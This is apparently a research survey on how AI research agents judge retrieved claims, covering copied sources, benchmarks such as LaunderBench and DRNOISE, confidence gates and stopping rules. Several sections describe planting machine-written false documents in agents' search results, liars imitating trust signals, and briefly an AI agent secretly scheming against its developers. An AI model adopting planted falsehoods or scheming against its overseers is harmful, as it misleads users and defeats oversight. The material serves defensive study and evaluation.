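The number of documents supporting an answer affected the results even when every document was correct. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers, kept one document for the first answer, and raised the number for the second from one to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model tended to leave out the answer with fewer documents. MADAM-RAG's accuracy changed less. When they added one to three documents with the same false answer, accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but was still the highest.

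Giving each document its own reader protects a correct answer that appears only once, but it also gives five copies of a false report five readers, none of which can look for new evidence. A later test in *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) suggests that this is a real weakness. It applied MADAM-RAG to a small model whose searches could return echoes of a false claim. MADAM-RAG reduced deference from 42% to 7% when the collection contained one echo, but only from 59% to 48% when it contained eight. MADAM-RAG also made the model abstain on 76% of questions when there were no echoes.

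### Five reports and five copies

When pages agree, an agent can make the opposite mistake and treat their agreement as proof. Suppose a claim starts out 80% likely to be false, so the odds that it is false are 4:1, and the agent finds five pages that make it. If each page had an 80% chance of making the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, one page divides the odds by four. Five independent pages divide them by 4⁵, or 1,024. If four of the pages copied the fifth, all five together divide the odds by only four.

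| What the agent knows about the five pages | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.4% |
| There is a 1% chance that four copied the fifth | 2.7% |
| There is a 10% chance that four copied the fifth | 18% |
| Four copied the fifth | 50% |

Even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of agreement. With L = 100, G = 10 and the usual check available once, the agent should use a claim unchecked only if the probability that it is false is below about 1.9%. A 1% chance of copying is enough to keep the probability for this claim above that limit.

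Extra pages that agree can raise the probability that a claim is false. If the chance of copying is 10% and twenty pages all make the claim, that probability rises to 47%. Even if the claim were true, twenty independent pages of this quality would all agree only about 1% of the time, so perfect agreement is strong evidence of copying.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines independence strictly. An agent traces each piece of evidence back to its original sources, and two pieces are independent only if both have acceptable original sources and share none of them. A page with no known origin therefore can't count as independent support.

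Sources can pass this test and still share an error. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that two sensors can pick up the same background noise, and two documents can depend on a source that neither mentions. People who want to look independent can also lie about where they got a claim. In the pump memo, two hospitals might count alarms separately but use the same faulty software.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the point to AI research. Suppose an AI agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Counting them as ten independent results would make scheming look very unlikely. But because one agent wrote them all, a flaw from its training could affect every paper. The papers may also share methods and have reviewers with the same biases.

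### Detecting copies

Websites often copy facts without crediting the source, so an agent may have to infer the copying from the content. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how to do this, using an example in which five sources list where five computer scientists worked. Only source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, and source 5 also introduced an error.

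| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
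| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. The copying shows up in the shared mistakes. Each question has only one right answer but many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree, but independent sources will rarely pick the same wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues give a formula for this. Let ε be the chance that a source gets a value wrong on its own, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of a copier's values that are copied. The odds that one of any two sources depends on the other change as follows.

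- Each true value they share multiplies the odds by 1 + cε/(1 − ε).
- Each false value they share multiplies the odds by 1 − c + cn/ε.
- Each value on which they differ multiplies the odds by 1 − c.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, these factors are 1.2, about 40, and 0.2. Suppose any two sources start with a one in five chance of being dependent. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two, which lowers the chance to about 2%. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, which raises it above 99.99%.

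The method next gives copies less weight. A source that copies from one other source still counts as 1 − c of a vote, here 0.2, because it may have found some of its values itself. This reduces Wisconsin's three votes to 1.4, so Microsoft Research wins with two. Carey's entry remains wrong, because BEA has 1.4 votes and its two rivals have one each. The method therefore also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate on other questions, which favours source 1.

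Using shared mistakes to detect copying is circular, because recognising the mistakes requires the true values, and finding the true values requires recognising the copies. Dong and colleagues start with a guess, then alternate between detecting copies and estimating the true values. The method also needs many values to compare. *Data Fusion* (2015) adds that sources with little in common may still be dependent, because a copier may take only a small part of another source's data.

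An agent checking one claim can look for signs of copying in the other details on the pages. If three pages about a product recall all misspell the maker's name in the same way, they probably share an origin.

Similar wording is another clue, but it is easy to disguise. *Evidence Laundering* (2026), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, examined research agents that treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. Yang and colleagues report that the effect shrank when a filter merged pages with the same underlying writing structure. They also tried this kind of filter on echoes without a shared structure, and it did not help. With eight echoes, their model's deference was 59% with or without the filter. Language models can readily do such rewriting, so different wording is now weak evidence that two pages are independent.

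### LaunderBench

Copying can mislead an agent even when the links between pages are visible. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models bundles of five web pages about invented places, people and things, so that the models could not already know the answers. In one bundle, every page dates a town's founding to 1204, but the citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing.

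The benchmark has 100 such scenarios in 20 subject areas. The weak origins include guesses on forums and blogs, unsourced wiki edits, and satire that somebody later took for fact. In some scenarios each page cites the one before it, in others every page cites the origin, and in others two chains of citations look separate but lead back to the same origin. Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control in which at least two independent primary sources support the same claim, so a model that doubted everything would fail the controls.

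Jiao and colleagues asked twelve models to answer a question from the pages and state how well established the answer was. Another model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established, and stronger judges agreed with its judgments about 98% of the time. The first two columns of figures come from this test, and the last two from a separate test of citation links. Every figure is the share of claims that the model presented as established.

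| Model | Weak origin | Independent sources | Links only, one origin | Links only, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
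| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven of the twelve models presented 29% to 96% of the weak claims as established, and the other five presented 0% to 5%. In 79% of the answers where the six worst models made this mistake, they cited agreement among several sources. When one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, none of the twelve models presented more than 4% of the claims as established.

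How often the models fail depends a lot on the scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the main set and GPT-5.5 screened it, and both were also among the models tested. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new scenarios, the commercial models split into the same two groups, but GPT-4o-mini's failure rate fell from 96% to 37% on one set and 47% on the other. These experiments therefore can't show how often agents make the mistake on the open web.

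A low failure rate in the main test doesn't prove that a model followed the citations, because the origin's own text often sounded doubtful. For the separate test, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of bundles in a neutral style. The bundles in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages rested on one origin or two.

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively. Claude Haiku had accepted 2% of the weak claims in the main test, but here it accepted 68% of those with one origin and 75% of those with two. It had apparently been reacting to doubtful language. When the researchers reworded the origins to say they were personal guesses, no model accepted more than 4% of the claims, whether there was one guess or two. An agent that relies on such language will miss a weak origin that sounds confident.

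### Passing on a verdict

A model may label a claim as weak and still present it as established. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for a label, it marked 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak or circular. They then had GPT-4o summarise the pages and answer from the summary alone, as happens when one agent passes its findings to another. It presented 76 of the weak claims as established. When they attached GPT-4o's own label for each claim to the summary, the number fell to 3.

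More detail about citation links helped GPT-4o-mini less than a plain verdict did. Across 30 scenarios, it still presented 22 claims as established when it had a full list of which page cited which, but none when it had a verdict on the type of source.

Jiao and colleagues therefore propose that one capable model read the pages, decide whether the support is independent, and pass on a fixed verdict with its summary. Given verdicts from Claude Opus, four cheaper models never presented a weak claim as established in 400 attempts, and they accepted all 384 well-supported claims. The verdict worked equally well as a data field or as a sentence from a template. When Opus wrote a free-form summary that had to explain the basis for the claim, the cheaper models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones, because Opus sometimes added other caveats.

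The cheaper models also follow wrong verdicts. When a weaker model mislabelled 41 of the weak claims as independently supported, each of the four presented 39 to 41 claims as established, all from the mislabelled group. Developers should therefore test the model that gives the verdicts on both weak and well-supported claims. Mistral-7B labelled all 100 weak claims correctly, but only because it called almost everything weak, including 95 of the 96 controls.

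In longer research tasks, AI systems can also recognise a problem without acting on it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, generated 5,933 misleading documents and gave them to three research systems. Models that examined the documents in isolation classified them as misleading, but the research agents could still adopt the documents' false conclusions. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not remove it, so Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence throughout the research.

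Checking whether sources are independent does not establish whether their claim is true. The forum user who guessed 1204 may have been right, and two independent records may both be wrong. When a claim has one weak origin, the agent should say so when reporting it, for example "Several pages give 1204, but all of them rely on one anonymous guess."

### Disagreement as a trigger for checking

An agent can't check everything, so it might check only the claims on which its sources disagree. If two pages give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, and few other signs of error are as certain. The agent can also notice the conflict in pages it has already retrieved, without running another search.

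But a false claim can go undisputed. No page disputes the claim in any of LaunderBench's 100 weak scenarios, so disagreement would not have triggered a check in any of them. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, including the hoax that a man named Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeated the false claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented one. Opus may have learned some of the answers in training, because in at least three cases it recalled that somebody had debunked the story.

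For ten of the real cases, Jiao and colleagues traced the claim to an unsourced Wikipedia edit. In six of these, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had copied the claim from it. Showing GPT-4o-mini the original edit did not help; it still presented seven of the ten claims as established. Showing it a page that explained the claim's origin or debunked the claim reduced that number to one. An agent may therefore need to find a page that contradicts the claim, and it won't look for one if it only checks claims already in dispute.

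Uncontested claims can contain many of the errors if there are enough of them, even when each one is unlikely to be false. Suppose an agent has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are contested. If 30% of the contested claims and 3% of the others are false, there are 30 false claims among the contested ones and 27 among the rest. The agent finds more errors per check by starting with the contested claims, but if it stops there, it misses nearly half of the errors.

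A rule that triggers a check whenever sources disagree could waste many checks on disputes about values or on conflicts that somebody has manufactured. A better rule would trigger a check only when a record or new data could settle the disagreement and the answer would affect what the agent does.

A lack of objections to a claim is good evidence for it only if somebody would probably have objected had it been wrong. Nurses would have complained by now if a popular pump's data sheet gave the wrong flow rate, but hardly anyone would bother to correct the sheet if it named the wrong designer.

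For claims that matter, the agent should therefore count how many independent origins it has found, even when every page agrees. This can be cheap when the links between pages are visible. Jiao and colleagues paid about 0.14 cents per scenario to have GPT-5-mini read the pages and give a verdict, not much more than the cheapest reread described earlier. But every bundle in their test showed which pages cited which. On the open web, many pages omit their sources, so finding the origin may take several searches. The agent should save those searches for high-stakes claims.

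Counting origins also makes deception harder. A liar can get past a check that looks only for disagreement by publishing five pages that agree on a subject nobody else has written about. If the agent also traces the claim, the liar has to invent separate origins that hold up when checked.

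## Choosing which claims to check from cheap signals

A gate is a quick test that decides whether an agent runs a more demanding check. It gives each claim a score, and the agent runs the check only if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In the pump memo, the agent might rate how sure it is of each claim and search for independent evidence for any claim it is less than 90% sure of. The score stands in for p in the earlier formula, so the gate helps only if claims with worse scores are false more often.

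Researchers first built methods for deciding whether a model should retrieve anything at all. Self-RAG (2023) trains a model to write special markers that trigger a search and rate the passages it returns. Adaptive-RAG (2024) trains a separate classifier to sort questions by complexity, which determines whether the system runs no search, one search or several. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) cite a comparison of 35 such methods in which simple measures of a model's uncertainty often did as well as elaborate systems. Most later experiments also concern retrieval, mathematics or code, so their results apply only indirectly to claims an agent has already retrieved.

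### What a gate has to beat

It is fairer to compare a gate with checking randomly picked claims for the same total effort than with checking every claim or none. A gate takes less effort than checking every claim and catches more errors than checking none, so it looks good in both of those comparisons. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 claims are false, and a check always gives the right answer. Checking 200 claims at random finds about 20 of the false ones. If a gate scores all 1,000 claims and the 200 with the worst scores include 60 false ones, checking those 200 finds three times as many.

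But scoring also takes effort. If scoring a claim takes a quarter as much effort as checking it, the agent has used the effort of 450 checks, which would have found 45 false claims if made at random. If scoring takes half as much effort as checking, the agent could have made 700 random checks and found 70 false claims, so it would do better without scoring.

Dong and colleagues apply this test to retrieval. In their method, a model first answers each question from memory. A gate then decides whether the model reads zero, one or five passages, based on its confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the words in that answer. A rival policy reads a fixed number of passages, or picks at random between two fixed numbers, under the same cap on the average number of passages read. The passages come either from a small pool for each question, which usually contains the answer, or from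 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, where the answer is harder to find. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy over the best rival policy.

| Questions and model | Source of passages | Answers corrected / spoiled by five passages | Gain, cap of half a passage | Gain, cap of two passages | Gain, cap of two, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Pool | 33.7% / 3.7% | 7.5 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
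| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Pool | 44.3% / 2.1% | 5.4 | 0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, Qwen3-8B | Pool | 18.9% / 2.8% | 2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 14.7% / 13.2% | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 16.9% / 8.4% | 2.9 | 0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 9.2% / 15.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 12.3% / 12.5% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

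When passages were scarce, the gate did best in all seven settings, because it gave them to the questions where the model was least sure. With a cap of two, it gained much only on Wikipedia, where passages often turned the model's right answer into a wrong one. Dong and colleagues prove that, with no cap, choosing perfectly for each question whether to retrieve beats the better of always and never retrieving by exactly the smaller of the two rates in the third column. If retrieval almost never does harm, an agent that can retrieve for every question may as well do so.

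The same reasoning applies to checks. The reference checker described earlier wrongly flagged 43% of genuine references, so an agent that used it would gain a lot from knowing when to skip it. But if only 2% of references are false, even a perfect gate could raise accuracy by at most two percentage points over never checking. That gain may still be worthwhile if a false reference does ten times as much harm as a missing one.

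The last column accounts for the time the gate itself takes. Qwen3-8B took about 107 milliseconds per TriviaQA question to answer from memory, and 132 to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. A gate that chose between those two options would have to skip retrieval on about 81% of questions before it saved any time. At equal time, the gate kept its advantage in only three of the seven settings. One of those gains depends on generous scoring. For Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, the gain before accounting for time fell from 3.5 points to 0.4 when the score also penalised long answers.

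An agent that checks claims may be in a better position, because it has already read the page and can state its confidence in only a few more words. The cost of scoring matters a lot if the next step is a reread that costs a tenth of a cent, but hardly at all if it is a search that costs a dollar.

Confidence was also a much better guide to whether to retrieve than to how much. Dong and colleagues looked at questions where adding the first passage either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. When they compared a corrected answer with a spoiled one, confidence was lower for the corrected answer 63% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the step from one passage to five, the figure was 44% to 58%. So an agent can use low confidence as a reason to start checking a claim, but it needs other evidence to decide how long to continue.

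### Stated confidence

The easiest score to obtain is the agent's own stated confidence. Researchers usually judge it by expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.4 means that confidence and accuracy are 40 percentage points apart on average.

Retrieved text doesn't fix this problem and can make it worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions with retrieved passages, and found average errors between 0.41 and 0.58. They then started from one correct passage and added two others. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, two models they examined closely made more mistakes but stayed about as confident as before. When the added passages were irrelevant,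 confidence went up. A gate based on this score could therefore pass a claim because the agent had read more pages, even irrelevant ones.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that searching also made a model more confident in its mistakes. The study compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions that all three got wrong. On Natural Questions, average confidence was 88% from memory, 90% when the model could search and 95% after training to search. Search raised overall accuracy, from 16% to 43% in the trained version, but made the remaining errors harder to spot. On mathematics problems where the model could run code, its confidence in wrong answers fell, from 97% to 87% on one set. A program that crashes gives clear feedback, while a false web page usually reads much like a true one, which is a reason to be careful about applying results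 from coding to retrieved claims.

It may help to ask an agent for its confidence before it answers. *DualStake* (2026) has a research agent state its confidence after each retrieval step as well as after its answer. Without further training, the extra questions left performance about the same. A score from before the answer is more useful to a gate, since the agent can still search. Asking earlier may also reduce overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and attributed this to a tendency to justify an action once the agent has committed to it.

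That paper concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking claims but needs correction before anyone treats it as a probability. Whether the correction matters depends on how the agent sets its threshold. If the agent can make only 20 checks, it can check the 20 claims with the lowest confidence, so only the order matters. Dong and colleagues recalibrated their scores in 50 combinations of setting and signal, and no decisions changed because the correction preserved the order of the scores.

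An agent that takes stakes into account needs more than a ranking of claims by how likely they are to be false. In the earlier example, one check was worthwhile above a 1.9% chance of falsehood when the loss was 100, but only above 33% when the loss was 5. To compare a dose with a founding year, the agent has to know roughly how often the claims it is "90% sure" of are true.

### From a probability to a decision

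Ding and colleagues designed Calibrate-Then-Act to meet this need. It estimates the relevant probabilities separately, corrects them, and puts them in the agent's prompt so that the agent can weigh them against the effort of looking further.

They first tested the reasoning alone in the box game described earlier, a version of the Pandora's box puzzle. When Qwen3-8B had the probabilities and could reason before acting, it followed the best policy in 94 of 100 games. It did so in 23 games without the probabilities, and in 20 with the probabilities but no reasoning step. In one game, the three boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and each look cut the reward to a fifth of its previous value, so the model should have guessed the second box at once. Without a reasoning step, it opened the first box, then the second, and guessed the third. The guess was right, but the two looks had cut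 the reward from 1 to 0.04.

For questions with optional retrieval, the same logic gives a simple rule. Let p_direct be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, p_ret the chance that it answers correctly after retrieving, and γ the factor by which retrieval multiplies the reward. The model should retrieve when

p_ret × γ ≥ p_direct.

Retrieving every time gave 57.8% accuracy in Ding and colleagues' test. If γ is 0.5, the left side is about 29%, so the model should retrieve whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is at or below that. An agent could use the same rule to decide whether to check a claim, by comparing its chance of being right with and without the check.

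The correction mentioned earlier, which cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, was a curve fitted on other questions. It maps each stated confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level, and the estimated accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

The effect on decisions was much smaller. Over 1,000 questions with γ between 0.1 and 0.65, never retrieving earned an average reward of 0.226 and always retrieving earned 0.213. A model given γ earned 0.283, and adding the corrected probabilities raised this by only 0.01, to 0.293. The probabilities did make the model more responsive to γ. Without them, it tended to answer if it could produce a plausible name and to retrieve otherwise. The estimate of p_ret was one average for all questions, but an agent that checks claims would also need to estimate which checks are likely to succeed.

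Ding and colleagues tested training on a different task, in which an agent must read a data file without knowing its format. The agent can run small tests of the format or run its code directly, and either step reduces the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested first, regardless of how much each step reduced the reward, and earned 0.259. The trained agent earned 0.268 when given format probabilities from a small predictor based only on the file's name. The difference was statistically significant only when running the code reduced the reward by no more than testing did.

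Bad probabilities lowered the agent's reward more than good ones raised it. Giving every format the same probability lowered the reward to 0.251. When Ding and colleagues swapped the probabilities so that the agent was 95% sure of a wrong format, the reward fell to 0.203, well below the reward of the agent with no probabilities. An agent may do better to treat a claim as uncertain than to rely on a confidence score that nobody has tested on similar claims.

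### Repeated samples

A developer can have a model answer the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, instead of asking it to rate its own confidence. If five attempts from memory produce five different names for a pump's designer, the model's answers to that question are unreliable.

Computing this agreement score can multiply the number of tokens a model uses. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested a majority vote over five samples on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 78.4%, but the model used about five times as many tokens. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever one of the samples contains it, would have reached 85.2%. The study used the samples to choose answers, so it is only rough evidence of how well agreement would identify which claims to check.

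Repeated sampling has a more basic weakness for retrieved claims, because it can't detect errors in the source. By reading the distributor's data sheet five times, an agent can catch a flow rate it misread, but not a mistake in the sheet itself. Agreement among samples is therefore more useful before the agent reads the page, when it measures the model's own knowledge, than afterward, when it mostly measures how clear the page is.

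### Trained predictors

A developer can also record which checks helped and train a small model to predict which future checks will help. Dip and colleagues did this for mathematics problems. After Qwen3-4B attempted a problem, their predictor determined whether Qwen3-4B would then test its answer, for example by substituting it back into the equations.

| Policy | Accuracy on MATH500 | Right answers made wrong | Tokens per problem |
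|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first attempt | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Always verify | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Verify where the gate predicts a benefit | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| Allow a first attempt twice as long | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 |

The gate did as well as verifying every answer, while verifying only 48% of them and making fewer correct answers wrong. But allowing the model a longer first attempt did about as well with 28% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, an easier set of problems, the gate verified only 3% of answers and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5%, and a longer first attempt again matched it. On CommonsenseQA, verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

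Much of the gate's success came from detecting unfinished attempts. On GSM8K, 38 of 1,319 attempts hit the length limit before finishing. Verification raised accuracy on those from 16% to 53%, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the finished attempts. On MATH500, a gate that used simple features, such as length and whether the attempt had finished, was only 0.4 points less accurate than one built on a language model.

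A false claim on a complete, well-written page comes with no such warning, so most of this signal won't carry over to retrieved claims, though part of it might. An agent can easily tell that it saw only a search extract, that a page failed to load, or that a table was cut off. The counterpart of the longer first attempt is to read the whole page before building a check for the errors that come from reading extracts.

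Coding agents are a closer comparison, because they take many steps and an early mistake can spoil later ones. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. On 500 software problems, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, the agent proposed alternatives at 3.43% of steps. The share of problems solved rose from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the original cost.

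Verifying more often was worse. When the small model, before any training, compared alternatives at every step, the agent solved 76.40% of problems at 2.26 times the cost. When the agent judged its own alternatives at every step, it solved 75.27% at 3.35 times the cost. In a preliminary run, the agent solved 75.0% with verification at every fifth step (21% of steps), slightly fewer than with no verification, and 76.6% with verification only at the final steps before submission (4% of steps).

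These gains are small, given that results varied by about a point from run to run. Zou and colleagues also count running the small model as free, but a developer who ran it on rented hardware would have to add that cost, as in the test by Dong and colleagues.

The bigger obstacle for retrieved claims is getting labeled examples to train a gate on. Zou and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 actions, running each one to see what it did and then having a stronger model grade it. A claim can't be tested by running it. People would need 12,500 hours to label 30,000 claims at 25 minutes each, the rate for the harder claims in DeepFact. A developer could use an automated checker instead, but the gate would then learn the checker's mistakes.

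### One threshold for different kinds of claim

The same confidence score can be less reliable for facts that change over time, and a single threshold ignores this difference. A model with 90% confidence in a company's founding date may be right about nine times in ten, but the same score for who runs a hospital today may reflect who ran it two years ago.

Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, examined a similar problem in coding and mathematics. Yang's method divided the model's uncertainty about each output by the expected effort of checking it, then checked the outputs with the highest ratios. With Qwen3-8B on 500 short programming tasks, 71% of answers were wrong in the quarter expected to take the most effort to check, but uncertainty hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones there. The method checked only 15% of that quarter, compared with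 31% of the quarter expected to take the least effort, where 42% of answers were wrong.

Setting a separate threshold for each quarter raised the share of checks that found an error by 3.4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the budget. However, a rule can raise this share just by checking less. Based on Yang's figures for Qwen3-8B with a 20% budget, both rules found about 64 wrong programs. Separate thresholds needed about 101 checks, compared with 107 for a single threshold, and made more of those checks on expensive programs.

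Separate thresholds can also make results worse. With the same model on mathematics problems and a 10% budget, they reduced the share of checks that found an error from 52% to 32%. Dividing the programming tasks into random groups also made results worse. Yang proposes trying both rules on examples with known answers, and using separate thresholds only if they help there and the groups clearly differ. This kept most of the gains on programming and avoided the loss on mathematics.

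Yang grouped tasks by cost rather than subject, so the results don't show which groups would suit retrieved claims. Grouping claims by how quickly the facts change seems promising. A developer could collect a few hundred claims about founding dates, office holders and product recalls, and compare the model's confidence with its accuracy in each group before setting thresholds.

### The look and reputation of the source

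All of these scores describe the model or its task. An agent can also judge a claim by its source, using the publisher's name, web address and writing style, which take no extra work to read. Zhu and colleagues used a system called MisKnow-Agent to test how these features affect research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents came in four styles and carried the names of invented institutions at three levels of authority. Filtering left the 5,933 documents mentioned earlier. In one example, documents praised a keyword in a chemistry program that doesn't exist and reported that 92% of research groups had adopted it.

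Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the search results of two open research systems, each running on three models. No report reached the false conclusions without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did when a single document was added. The researchers then varied one feature at a time, normally with up to three documents, and ran some of the same tests on Gemini Deep Research.

| Feature | Open systems, reports adopting the false conclusion | Gemini Deep Research |
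|---|---|---|
| Authority: high, medium, low | 61.0%, 57.7%, 46.2% | 54%, 46%, 8% |
| Style: paper, blog, news, social post | 61.0%, 53.0%, 44.0%, 37.5% | 54%, 41%, 34%, 28% |
| Place in search results: front, spread out, back | 66.2%, 65.5%, 64.5% | Not tested |
| Arrival: start, during research, just before writing | 40.5%, 44.2%, 85.5% | Not tested |
| Number of documents: one, three, five | 54.7%, 61.0%, 58.3% | 27%, 54%, 50% to 56% |

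The agents did respond to the source's authority, but authority here meant only a publisher's name and web address, because Zhu and colleagues told the writing model to keep the quality equal. The form of the writing made a bigger difference in the open systems. The same falsehood succeeded 23.5 points more often as a paper than as a social post, so a gate that exempted anything resembling a paper from checking would have let through the most effective falsehoods.

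A false claim's position in the search results hardly mattered, but its timing mattered a great deal. False claims found early sometimes disappeared as the agent found other evidence, while those found just before writing usually went straight into the report. An agent could therefore lower its threshold for checking claims that it finds late. Similarly, verification in the coding results helped most in the final steps.

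Models recognised the documents as misleading when they examined them in isolation. Zhu and colleagues guaranteed this by keeping only documents that five models with search all called misleading, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models detect lies in general. However, three of those five models also ran the research agents, so the agents could have checked the documents, but nothing triggered a check.

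Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the open systems. Instructing the system to treat retrieved information as unverified and to confirm any claim that affects the conclusion lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent recheck the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, adoption was 15–62%, and for one model the combination was worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them. The experiment didn't measure how many true claims the defences removed.

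### Signals that an author can imitate

Polish is evidence that a page is accurate only if honest authors produce polished pages more often than liars do. Suppose a formal, well-referenced style is four times as common on accurate pages as on false ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing that style divides the odds that a claim is false by four. If liars adopt the style until it is equally common on both kinds of page, the agent learns nothing from it. Language models have made the style very easy to imitate, as Zhu and colleagues' documents show.

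Other signals have the same weakness, though less obviously. An author can make a page match the query better by repeating likely search terms. Padding might raise the agent's stated confidence, given what Liu and colleagues found about irrelevant passages. A trained predictor is harder to manipulate by guesswork, but an author who can run the same predictor can rewrite a page until it passes.

The signals most likely to remain useful against a liar are those that the page's author doesn't write. One is the model's confidence in the claim before it reads the page, though a liar may have planted the claim in its training data, and the score is of little use for recent events. Another is what others have written about the publisher, which lateral reading can find with little effort. An invented institute can have an impressive name, but it will usually lack a history of mentions by people with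 no stake in it. A determined liar can fake those mentions too, but this takes more work, so the signal is most reliable when the liar has little to gain.

An agent can also check some claims at random, so that nobody can predict which ones it will check. Suppose each claim that its gate would otherwise pass has a 10% chance of being checked. If a page has ten false claims that all get past the gate, there is a 65% chance that the agent will check at least one of them, however well the page's author has imitated an honest source. The random checks cost money and will mostly fall on true claims, but they also show the developer how often the gate passes something false, which checking the rejected claims can't show.

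## Deciding when to stop checking

Once a gate has triggered a check, the agent needs a stopping rule, which determines when it stops checking and accepts, rejects or qualifies the claim. An agent can err by stopping before it finds the decisive evidence or by continuing when there is nothing left to find.

Suppose the hospital also asks which of its three pump suppliers delivered every order on time last year. A trade magazine names one, but the delivery records, spread over a dozen documents, show it was another. The agent stops too early if it accepts the magazine's answer. Now suppose instead that the search tool for those records is broken and returns pages about other hospitals. The agent goes on too long if it rewords its query thirty times. Telling the agent either to search more or to search less makes one of these errors worse.

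### Stopping at a direct answer

*DRNOISE* (2026) measures the first error with 100 tasks in which the agent must work out an answer from ordinary business records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent must match supplier codes to names, find each certificate's expiry date, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. Two separate chains of records lead to the answer, Brindle Components, but no single record states it.

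The researchers ran each task with the true records alone, then again with one added document that gave a false answer. For the supplier task, the added document was a short trade-magazine review that named Orison Fabrication as meeting both conditions. The review contained no hidden instructions, and all the true records were still available.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Adopted the false answer on tasks it had solved |
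|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

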